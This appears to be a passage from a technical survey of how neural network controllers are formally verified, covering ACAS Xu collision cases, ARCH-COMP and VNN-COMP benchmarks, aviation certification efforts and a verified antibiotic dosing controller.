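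When the distance has fallen to 54,540 feet, the network outputs a weak right turn. It continues to output right turns, weak or strong, for the rest of the encounter. The ownship turns almost 90 degrees, back into the intruder's path. The aircraft are 253.5 feet apart 61 seconds after the start.

Developers often judge a collision avoidance system by comparing the number of near-collisions with and without it over many simulated encounters. Bak and Tran point out that a system can do well on this measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

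The other published cases have different causes. In one, the network advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the ownship is too slow for the turn to help. In another, which lasts 159 seconds, the advice changes from weak left to strong right just as the intruder passes directly behind the ownship. At that moment, the network's input for the intruder's direction jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, the opposite end of its range, although the aircraft have hardly moved relative to each other.

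These encounters are rare. Bak and Tran also simulated 150 million random encounters at equal altitude, and about one in 88,000 ended in a collision. In those collisions, the intruder averaged 998 feet per second and the ownship 133. Aircraft seldom meet at such different speeds, although the networks' stated range includes them.

Because slow ownships caused most of the trouble, Bak and Tran tried again with the ownship's speed limited to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. Every search ran out of states to explore, after 3.7 million cases and 32 minutes, which proved the system with rounded inputs safe at these speeds. An engineer who wanted to rely on the proof would have to build the rounding into the aircraft. At speeds of 950 to 1,000 feet per second, they found another collision in the original networks, with a final distance of 498.5 feet, just under the limit of 500.

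Checking only once a second also weakens the proof. Two aircraft approaching head-on at these speeds can close by more than 2,000 feet between checks, so they could pass undetected through the forbidden circle, which is only 1,000 feet across. Bak and Tran say that the method could be extended to continuous time. This gap does not affect the collisions they found, because each one occurs at the moment of a check.

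### What follows for the ten properties

The networks in this experiment do not satisfy their specification, so it does not show that networks can satisfy a specification and still crash. Katz and colleagues had already found violations of properties 2 and 8 in these networks, which were an early prototype. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) reports that 34 of the 45 networks violate property 2, and that in one of them the violations fill at least 2.35 per cent of the property's region. We also cannot draw certain conclusions from the collisions about later versions of ACAS Xu or about the lookup table.

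Proving the ten properties cannot establish that the system avoids collisions, because a network could satisfy all ten and still give the same fatal sequence of advice in the encounter where the ownship turns into the intruder's path. No moment of that encounter falls within the region that any of the properties covers. Properties 1 to 4 apply only when the ownship flies at 980 feet per second or more, properties 5 and 6 only when the aircraft have almost exactly opposite headings, and properties 7 to 10 only when they are at different altitudes.

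Julian and Kochenderfer, who both helped to write the ten properties, call such input-output properties "only sanity checks" in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019). But they do not dismiss open-loop properties, and they cite their own earlier work, which derived a stronger kind from how aircraft move.

### Deriving a rule from the aircraft's motion

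*Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) gives the derivation for VerticalCAS, a simplified open-source system that orders climbs and descents instead of turns. A near mid-air collision here means two aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other, and τ is the time until they lose horizontal separation.

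The first step is to work out where one advisory leads. Suppose both aircraft are in level flight at the same altitude, and the advice is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared. The ownship reaches the required rate after 3.1 seconds, by which time it has climbed 39 feet, so from then on

height gained after t seconds = 25t − 39 feet.

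This exceeds 100 feet after about 5.6 seconds, so the advisory is safe only if τ is longer than that. Otherwise, the ownship is still too close when the intruder arrives.

That test is too strict, because the system can change its advice a second later. Julian and colleagues therefore use a weaker condition, "safeable", from an earlier verification of the ACAS X lookup table. An advisory is safeable if, after the pilot has followed it for one second, the strongest climb or the strongest descent then available would still avoid the intruder. The property for each advisory a is

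for all x, if a is not safeable at x but some other advisory is, then the network does not choose a.

This is still an open-loop property, but if it holds for every advisory and the pilot responds as the model assumes, it guarantees safety over the whole encounter. Suppose a safeable advisory exists at the start. The network must choose one, and by definition a collision can still be avoided a second later. A safeable advisory therefore exists then too, and the same argument applies each second until the aircraft have passed.

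To check the property with Reluplex, Julian and colleagues had to replace the curved boundaries of the regions with straight lines, always erring on the side of calling an advisory unsafe. The networks also do not receive the horizontal closing speed, so the researchers assumed the worst case, in which the aircraft never regain horizontal separation once they lose it. They divided the regions into 42,032 queries, which took 11 hours.

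Reluplex found 3,957 counterexamples. In two thirds of them the network advised "clear of conflict", sometimes with a collision imminent. Others show a problem with the property itself. In some situations, only a climb avoids a collision if the intruder is slightly lower, and only a descent does if it is slightly higher, so the network must switch between them at exactly one point. A trained network only approximates the right policy, so it will switch at slightly the wrong point. Julian and colleagues conclude that no network can meet this requirement in all situations, and suggest checking only the states where at least two advisories are safeable.

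The derivation shows what a sufficient property looks like, but it did not produce a network that satisfies one. *Safe Predictors for Enforcing Input-Output Specifications* (2020) instead built the condition into the predictor. The resulting predictor never gave an unsafeable advisory and was about as accurate as an ordinary network.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) divides the work in a similar way. Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for proofs about software and physical motion together. An earlier proof in this language defines an envelope of permitted advisories and shows that any controller that stays inside it avoids collisions indefinitely. The remaining step is to check whether the network stays inside the envelope. One vertical collision-avoidance network did not. After advising the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute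 or more, it advised a descent at the same rate when that was unsafe.

### Following every flight forwards

Julian and Kochenderfer's method in *Guaranteeing Safety* needs no derived property. They divide the possible situations into cells and use the verifier ReluVal to find every advisory that a network might give in each cell. They then use the equations of motion to work out which cells the aircraft could be in a second later, and repeat this step until the set of reachable cells stops changing. If that set never includes a collision, the system is safe.

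For VerticalCAS, with an intruder in level flight, the proof succeeded. It still succeeded when the pilot's acceleration could differ from the expected value by up to 5 feet per second squared, although the guaranteed vertical separation when the aircraft met fell from 390 to 101 feet. The proof failed when the pilot might take three seconds to respond. The network could order a descent while the pilot was still following an earlier order to climb. Once the ownship had passed above the intruder, the network could reverse its order to a climb, and then reverse it again. Preventing the second reversal restored the proof.

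Safety was harder to prove for HorizontalCAS, the turning version. The proof worked when the ownship flew at exactly 200 feet per second, the intruder flew at exactly 185, and both followed their expected turn rates exactly. With slight deviations, the proof failed until the researchers retrained the networks to alert more often. With position errors of 5 per cent, or with two equally fast aircraft, they could not prove safety. This does not mean a collision would occur, because the method overestimates the range of positions the aircraft can reach.

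Bak and Tran later ran their backward search on the 45 ACAS Xu networks at the same two speeds and proved the rounded system safe in about a minute. At other speeds, the same networks steer a slow aircraft into the path of a fast one, so whether the closed-loop system can be proved safe depends on the speeds chosen.

Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, analysed the ACAS Xu networks in continuous time, so that they would not miss a collision between two checks. They fixed the aircraft speeds at 700 and 600 feet per second and assumed that the ownship first detects the intruder at 8,000 feet. After 12 days of computing, they had proved 90.3 per cent of the starting states safe. The share was lowest, about 75 per cent, for intruders that approached from ahead on the left or right. The remaining states may be safe too, because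 the method also counts a state as unproved if the intruder might still be within range after 20 seconds.

Clavière and colleagues defend this approach by arguing that engineers cannot derive a neural network's requirements from those for the whole aircraft, as they normally do for components, because the network's intended behaviour exists only as a set of examples. The safeable condition partly answers this argument. It does translate a requirement for the aircraft into one for the network, but only because the motion of two aircraft is simple enough to write down.

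### System-level goals in ARCH-COMP

VNN-COMP has a closed-loop counterpart in ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition for tools that verify physical systems under computer control. The organisers do not rank the tools. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) lists four participants in the 2026 neural network category: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. The 12 benchmarks were the same as in 2025. Each consists of a network, equations for the system it controls (the plant), a set of starting states, and a goal with a time limit.

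One benchmark is a cruise controller. The car in front is 79 to 100 metres ahead and travels at about 32 metres per second when it begins to brake. The car with the network follows at about 30 metres per second. For the next five seconds, the property requires

distance ≥ 10 + 1.4 × (speed of the following car).

All four tools proved the property, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds. Any driver would recognise the goal, but the published equations show that the property requires little of the network. A car that ignored the braking of the car in front and held its speed would still be about 67 metres behind after five seconds, when the rule requires about 52. It would break the rule before the seventh second and hit the car in front after about ten. A controller that did nothing would therefore pass, but it would fail if the time limit were longer.

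The VerticalCAS benchmark has the opposite problem. Its scenario starts 25 seconds before the two aircraft lose horizontal separation, with the ownship 129 to 133 feet above the intruder and already descending. For each of the next ten seconds, the ownship must be more than 100 feet above or below the intruder. The property should hold for every acceleration the pilot might choose, but tools that cannot handle all of them may assume that the pilot always chooses the middle one, or always the one that brings the aircraft closest.

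| Initial descent | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | holds | holds |
| 22.5 ft/s | holds | violated |
| 25.5 ft/s | violated | violated |
| 28.5 ft/s | violated | violated |

CORA and CROWN-Reach agree on all eight verdicts, and JuliaReach, which tried only the middle acceleration, agrees on its four. However, no network could satisfy the property in the last two rows. Under the benchmark's rules, an aircraft can accelerate upwards at no more than a third of gravity. If it starts 129 feet above the intruder, descending at 25.5 feet per second, and immediately accelerates upwards at that limit, it is still only 99.5 feet above the intruder two seconds later. These violations come from the choice of starting states, so they can't be used to judge the quality of the network's advice.

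They are not collisions either. The property applies while the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from losing horizontal separation, so an ownship that passed within 100 feet of the intruder's altitude would have time to move away. The benchmark's description also mistakenly gives the advisories' climb rates as 1,500 and 2,500 feet per second, which are faster than sound, instead of feet per minute.

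### Putting the plant inside the network

VNN-COMP tools cannot take equations of motion as input, so two of the competition's benchmarks encode the motion in the network file. Both use the same kind of reasoning as the safeable condition, in which applying a single-step property repeatedly gives a guarantee over time.

Cersyve covers common control tasks with two to six state variables. Its safety certificate is an additional network that marks some states as safe. As Ladner and colleagues describe it, the verifier checks two conditions throughout a bounded state space: every state marked safe must meet the task's safety constraint, and the next state after it must also be marked safe. If both hold, a system that starts in a marked state stays safe for as long as it runs, so the specification needs no time limit. However, neither condition requires the marked region to be large, so a certificate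 that marked no states would satisfy both.

The proposers supply two versions of each certificate, one after initial training and one after fine-tuning. In 2026, α,β-CROWN found violations in six of the 12 instances, and these may well be the six certificates without fine-tuning. If so, the benchmark shows that verification can separate finished certificates from unfinished ones, as an engineer would want.

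LSNC-ReLU, the drone benchmark, requires an energy-like function V to decrease, but this requirement applies only within a ring of states. Once V drops below the ring's lower limit, nothing in that instance prevents the drone from returning to the ring. Proving that the drone settles at its target would require further proofs for the states where V is below that limit.

The proof also relies on a small trained network that approximates the drone's physics. If the approximation is slightly wrong, V might decrease in the model but increase in real flight. An engineer could allow for this by bounding the error and requiring V to decrease by a larger amount, but the benchmark's description does not mention such a margin.

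### How realistic are the models?

Most of these plants are much simpler than the machines they represent. In ARCH-COMP's airplane benchmark, the mass, the three main moments of inertia and the acceleration due to gravity all equal 1, and there is no separate model of the air. All three tools run on it found violations, but these are violations by a simplified model, not a real airplane. No network in the category has more than a thousand neurons.

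The ACAS Xu model looks more realistic because it uses the real system's speeds and turn rates, but Bak and Tran's safety proof depends on turns that many aircraft could not make. To turn at 3 degrees per second in level flight, an aircraft has to bank by about 58 degrees at 1,000 feet per second and by about 63 degrees at 1,200. The proof covers exactly these speeds, and the model lets the aircraft reach the full turn rate instantly. The collision at 114 feet per second is more convincing on this point, because the same turn rate needs a bank of only about 11 degrees at that speed.

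Small modelling choices can also reverse a verdict. In most ARCH-COMP benchmarks, the network reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its output in between, as a digital controller does. Immrax cannot represent this, so it models the network as responding continuously. On the single pendulum benchmark, it found a violation, while the other three tools included the intervals and proved the property for the same network.

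The people who choose the starting states and time limits are mostly the researchers who build the tools. ARCH-COMP selects its benchmarks in an online forum that anyone can join, and Sasaki and colleagues say that reaching agreement required compromises that may favour some tools. The benchmark descriptions do not derive the ranges of starting states from records of real operation. When a proof fails, a team may shrink these ranges. CORA proved the cart-pole benchmark, in which a moving cart balances a pole, only after its developers had cut each range to 40 per cent of its width, which left less than 3 per cent of the original set of starting states. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor benchmark only for ranges a hundredth as wide in each of six dimensions, or one part in a trillion of the original set, although CORA and CROWN-Reach proved it for the whole set.

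Bak and Tran had less freedom to choose which cases to search, because they took their speed ranges from the networks' training data and allowed every starting position outside the sensor range. Their search therefore included slow ownships and very fast intruders, which Clavière and colleagues had excluded by fixing the speeds. Most of the collisions occurred in these cases.

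## What do industry and certification ask of the properties?

A company that wants to put a neural network on an aircraft has to persuade a regulator that the network is safe. Each property in its application has to represent a requirement that the product must meet, and the company has to defend that connection, whereas a property in a competition only has to separate good verifiers from weaker ones.

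### Why certification looks at the whole network

Aviation authorities approve ordinary software partly by tracing each piece of code back to a requirement. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a talk from the aerospace company Collins, explains why this fails for networks. Neither a network's weights nor the lines of code that run it represent design choices that someone could trace to a specific requirement. Measuring how much of the code the tests exercise doesn't help either, because it is too easy to reach 100 per cent. The developer instead has to show that training has not introduced unintended behaviour, which Cofer divides into three questions:

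- Generalisation: how does the network respond to inputs that lie between its training points?
- Stability: can a small change to a training point cause a large change in the output?
- Robustness: how does the network respond near the edge of its operational design domain, the range of conditions it is meant for?

These terms don't match the competition's. VNN-COMP's local robustness corresponds to Cofer's stability, so a proof of local robustness around a typical input doesn't show how the network behaves at the edge of its operating range. An applicant who overlooked the difference could submit a valid proof for the wrong objective.

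Cofer lists other mathematical reasoning and extremely dense test data as alternatives to formal proof, and suggests that some simple systems could round their inputs to the training points, much as Bak and Tran did in their collision search. In 2023 Cofer thought that networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs could qualify even for the most critical aircraft functions, but that complex networks, such as those that process images, could not yet meet the objectives.

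Another approach is to monitor the network in flight. Cofer describes a collision-avoidance demonstration with two planners, a neural network and a backup. A separate monitor program predicts where each plan would take the aircraft and selects one. The engineers tested this arrangement with a deliberately defective network. Monitoring reduces what they have to prove about the network, but they have to trust the monitor and the backup.

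### The Collins remaining-life estimator

The competition benchmark most clearly linked to certification also came from Collins. The benchmark's three convolutional networks estimate how much longer a mechanical part, such as a bearing, will last. Each takes 400 to 800 sensor measurements from several successive moments and returns one estimate. Airlines could use such estimates to replace parts when they wear out instead of on a fixed schedule.

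The same application is the test case in ForMuLA, a joint project of Collins and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which reported in April 2023. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, formal methods can help assess a model's stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour, which are all among the agency's certification objectives. The table below matches the benchmark's properties to these objectives. The ranges come from Ladner and colleagues, but the last column is an interpretation.

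| Property | Rule | Ranges | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | If a few measurements change, the estimate changes little | 2 to 16 measurements, changed by 5 to 40% | Stability |
| Monotonicity | If measurements shift in one direction, the estimate moves in the expected direction | shifts of 5 to 20% | Intended behaviour |
| If-then | If the measurements lie in given ranges, the estimate lies in an expected range | several widths | Intended behaviour |

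Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, describe stability and monotonicity as non-functional requirements, meaning that they concern the quality of the estimator's behaviour, not its main task of giving correct answers. A network that predicted the same life for every bearing could satisfy both. The if-then rules come closest to checking correctness. Kirov and Rollini thank two people for the bearing data and for feedback on the estimator and its properties, so someone familiar with the application probably reviewed the rules.

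The description in the competition report doesn't derive the percentages from measured sensor errors or specify what they are percentages of. A limit of 16 changed measurements may also be too low to cover sensor drift, a common fault that affects a sensor's measurement at every moment in the time window and so could change more than 16 inputs.

### From every flight to the test flights

The requirements apply to every input the estimator might receive, but verifying them over the whole input space is hard. *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaces each global property with a set of local ones around the points of a test dataset. It combines bound propagation with a search for counterexamples by simulation. A footnote leaves justifying the replacement and bounding the error it introduces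 to future work.

This step matters a great deal for the robustness properties. If 16 of 400 measurements may vary, data from a new flight falls inside the region only if the other 384 match their recorded values exactly, which will practically never happen. The proofs show that the estimator is steady around recorded flights, so the regulator needs other grounds for accepting that new flights will be similar.

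In the 2026 competition, the properties held in 45 of the 62 instances and were violated in the other 17. Ladner and colleagues do not break these verdicts down by property, although an engineer would care which properties were violated. It may be reasonable for the estimate to change a lot when 16 measurements move by 40 per cent, but an estimate that rises as a bearing wears out is a defect. The sampling tool SobolBox found all 17 violations, so proof methods were needed only for the 45 instances that held.

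EASA concluded in 2023 that formal tools needed further development before they could handle larger models. Seven tools settled every instance for this estimator, which has at most 262,000 parameters, so its size is no longer a problem. A second Collins benchmark, in the extended track, has about 1.2 million inputs, as many as a colour image of 640 by 640 pixels. α,β-CROWN settled all six instances in this benchmark within the one-hour limit for each. The competition report does not describe their properties, so the result is better evidence of the verifier's capacity than of the network's safety.

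### What other aerospace companies verify

Other aerospace work relies on similar properties. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, considers surrogate models, which are networks that replace slow simulations. The property lets each input vary by 5 per cent of its own value and requires every output to stay between a lower and an upper limit:

for all z with |zⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ 0.05·|xⱼ| for every input j, lᵢ(x) ≤ fᵢ(z) ≤ uᵢ(x) for every output i.

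Such a rule adapts to quantities of different sizes, but if an input is zero, 5 per cent of it is also zero, so the property allows no error in that input.

Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at the aerospace company Thales, study networks that detect faults on board satellites. They use the verifier Marabou to measure how far an input can change before the network's output becomes unstable, so they don't have to choose a radius in advance. An engineer still has to compare the measured radius with the satellite's sensor noise to know whether it is large enough.

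Boeing has also worked with verification researchers. Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues used the verifier Venus to look for the conditions under which each of two Boeing neural-network systems operates safely. Cofer reports results from the verifier Marabou on a Boeing collision-avoidance network whose rules resemble those for ACAS Xu. The network always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. But it did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance, which Cofer classifies as unintended behaviour. A company can act on that finding because the rule is a plain description of what the aircraft should have done.

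### Where the rules stood in 2026

EASA publishes its guidance as concept papers, and the latest covers machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them. According to EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, the concept papers do not settle which methods are efficient and practicable ways to comply. The MLEAP research project investigated this question for data quality, generalisation and robustness, and its test cases included a version of ACAS Xu for drones. EASA plans to use the findings in a separate rulemaking task, RMT.0742. The ForMuLA report likewise recommends no specific method or tool.

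SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, are jointly developing the main industry standard, which will appear as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. According to Cofer's outline of an earlier draft, a developer must define the operating conditions, show that the data represent them, and then verify generalisation, stability and robustness. In *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, a keynote at the 2026 DATE electronics conference, Kirov described the standard as still in development.

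ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, sets out a methodology for using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks in any industry. Because it focuses on robustness, it is less useful for rules specific to one application, such as how an estimate should respond to wear.

The US Federal Aviation Administration has sponsored a different approach. Paul, Prince and colleagues, most of them from GE Aerospace, apply "Overarching Properties" to an automated system that aligns an aircraft with a runway. These properties are three broad claims that a developer must support. Intent means that the specified behaviour is the behaviour people want, correctness means that the system implements that behaviour, and innocuity means that anything else in the system does no unacceptable harm. A verifier can supply evidence of correctness. Most benchmarks leave intent unexamined, but this approach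 requires the developer to argue for it explicitly.

Neither Cofer nor EASA reports that a regulator has approved a network because of a proof. Cofer says ForMuLA proposed formal methods as an "anticipated means of compliance", and EASA describes its results as demonstrations on an estimator for maintenance on the ground.

### A dosing rule in clinical units

The Collins proofs stop at the network. Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, started instead from a requirement for a whole treatment and worked back to a property of the network. Vancomycin is an antibiotic with a narrow safe range. Too little fails to cure the infection and too much can damage the kidneys, which happened to 31.7 per cent of patients in one clinical study they cite. Their network reads five quantities and chooses a dose every 12 hours. The specification, written in Vehicle, gives their ranges in units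 that a doctor can check:

- drug concentration: from zero to the safe limit
- temperature: 36.5 to 40 °C
- white blood cell count: 7,500 to 20,000 per microlitre
- age: 18 to 89 years
- weight: 50 to 100 kg

The requirement is that the concentration never exceeds the safe limit, however many doses the patient receives. The researchers model the body as a single volume V that absorbs the drug at rate kₐ and eliminates it at rate kₑ. A dose D then adds this much to the concentration after t hours:

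C(D, t) = D·kₐ / (V·(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)).

The added concentration rises to a peak and then falls. The peak comes after ln(kₐ/kₑ) / (kₐ − kₑ) hours, and its height is proportional to the dose. If p is the height for one unit of the drug, the property of the network f is

for all concentrations c from 0 to the limit, c + p·f(c) ≤ limit.

With illustrative values of kₐ = 1 per hour, kₑ = 0.1 per hour and V = 50 litres, the peak comes after about 2.6 hours and each milligram adds about 0.0155 mg per litre. If the limit is 40 mg per litre and the patient's concentration is 30, the network may output a dose of at most about 646 mg.

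This property covers a single decision, but it is enough to keep the total below the limit throughout treatment if doses are spaced so that each peaks before the next. At every decision, the contributions of earlier doses are already falling, and the new dose can add no more than the remaining margin. The total therefore stays below the limit until the next decision, when the same argument applies, so the guarantee holds however long treatment lasts. Sirman and colleagues proved this in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and used Marabou to verify the network's property. This combination of a mathematical argument about the system and a separate check of the network resembles the approach behind the aircraft rules derived from equations of motion.

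### What the dosing proof assumes

Rocq links the two proofs by accepting Marabou's result as an axiom, so a bug in Marabou would invalidate the conclusion. Marabou also cannot handle strict inequalities, which forced a change to the property. When the concentration is within 1 per cent of the limit, the network must output less than a small number ε, and the proof counts such a dose as zero. The proof therefore applies to a real pump only if the pump withholds these tiny doses.

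The formal theorem is also slightly narrower than the requirement. Its running total includes only the doses that the controller gives, not any drug already in the blood at the start, even though that drug affects the size of the first dose. The same argument would cover the earlier drug if its concentration were already falling. The paper's explanation of how to round the exponential terms swaps two cases, but the specification has them right.

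A doctor might raise more basic objections. The model assumes that patients swallow the drug, but hospitals normally give vancomycin intravenously for severe infections because the gut absorbs very little of it. The range for white blood cell counts excludes many healthy people, whose counts are often below 7,500, so a patient who recovers could fall outside the verified region. The property also guards only against overdoses, so a network that always gave a negligible dose would satisfy it and leave the infection untreated.

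Sirman and colleagues derived the property themselves. They are affiliated with four universities and an oil-services company's research centre, but no hospital. They trained the network on simulated decisions for 50 invented patients and did not evaluate how well it treats anyone, since they wanted to demonstrate the method. The demonstration works, partly because it uses clinical units. A pharmacologist can object to a temperature range or a route of administration, which would be hard if the file contained only rescaled numbers.

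### How far verified properties reach

The remaining-life estimator and the dosing controller are tiny by current AI standards. The largest network in the documented 2026 benchmarks, VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters. Kimi K2, a language model Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion, roughly 7,000 times as many.

Parameter counts also exaggerate what verifiers have achieved, because the largest networks come with few varying inputs or easy structures:

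| Benchmark | Largest network | Inputs that vary | What the property requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | from one pixel to all 150,528 values | the class stays the same |
| cGAN | 68 million | 5 | the pictured vehicle is at the requested distance |
| TLL Verify Bench | 67 million, many of them zero | 2 | the output stays above or below a random number |
| Collins remaining life | 262,000 | 2 to 16 for robustness | the estimate changes little |
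| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | an aircraft rule |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | 30 | the sentence keeps its class |

One new benchmark, smart_turn_multimodal, seems to involve a component of a voice assistant. Its name matches *Smart Turn Multimodal*, an open model that uses sound and video to predict whether a person has finished speaking. The model uses mouth movements and gaze to interpret pauses that are ambiguous in the audio. It has about 20 million parameters and extends Pipecat's *Smart Turn v3.x*, which has 8 million and uses only sound. The benchmark exists only in VNN-LIB 2.0, which would make sense for a network with separate inputs for sound and video.

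If this is the network, the competition now includes a kind of model that could appear in ordinary products. But the competition report doesn't state the property, so we can't yet tell whether the violations in all 50 instances are faults in the model.

None of the competition's 30 benchmarks contains a model that writes text. SafeNLP comes closest, but its verifier examines a small classifier of sentence embeddings rather than the language model that computes them. Its proposers cite earlier work on certifying text classifiers, which also checked local robustness, in this case to word substitutions and deletions. Ladner and colleagues also cite *ZonoGPT* (2026), in which members of the NeuralSAT team work towards a method of bounding the computations of large GPT models.

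Better bounds would not provide the properties to verify. A chatbot generates its answer one fragment at a time, and each fragment becomes input for the next, so even a short reply takes many runs of the network, as in a control system. For the dosing controller, "too much" was a number of milligrams, but for a chatbot that gives medical advice, someone would have to define which possible questions ask about a dose and which answers are dangerous. A second network could classify the questions and answers, but this would have the same drawback as the stop-sign detector.
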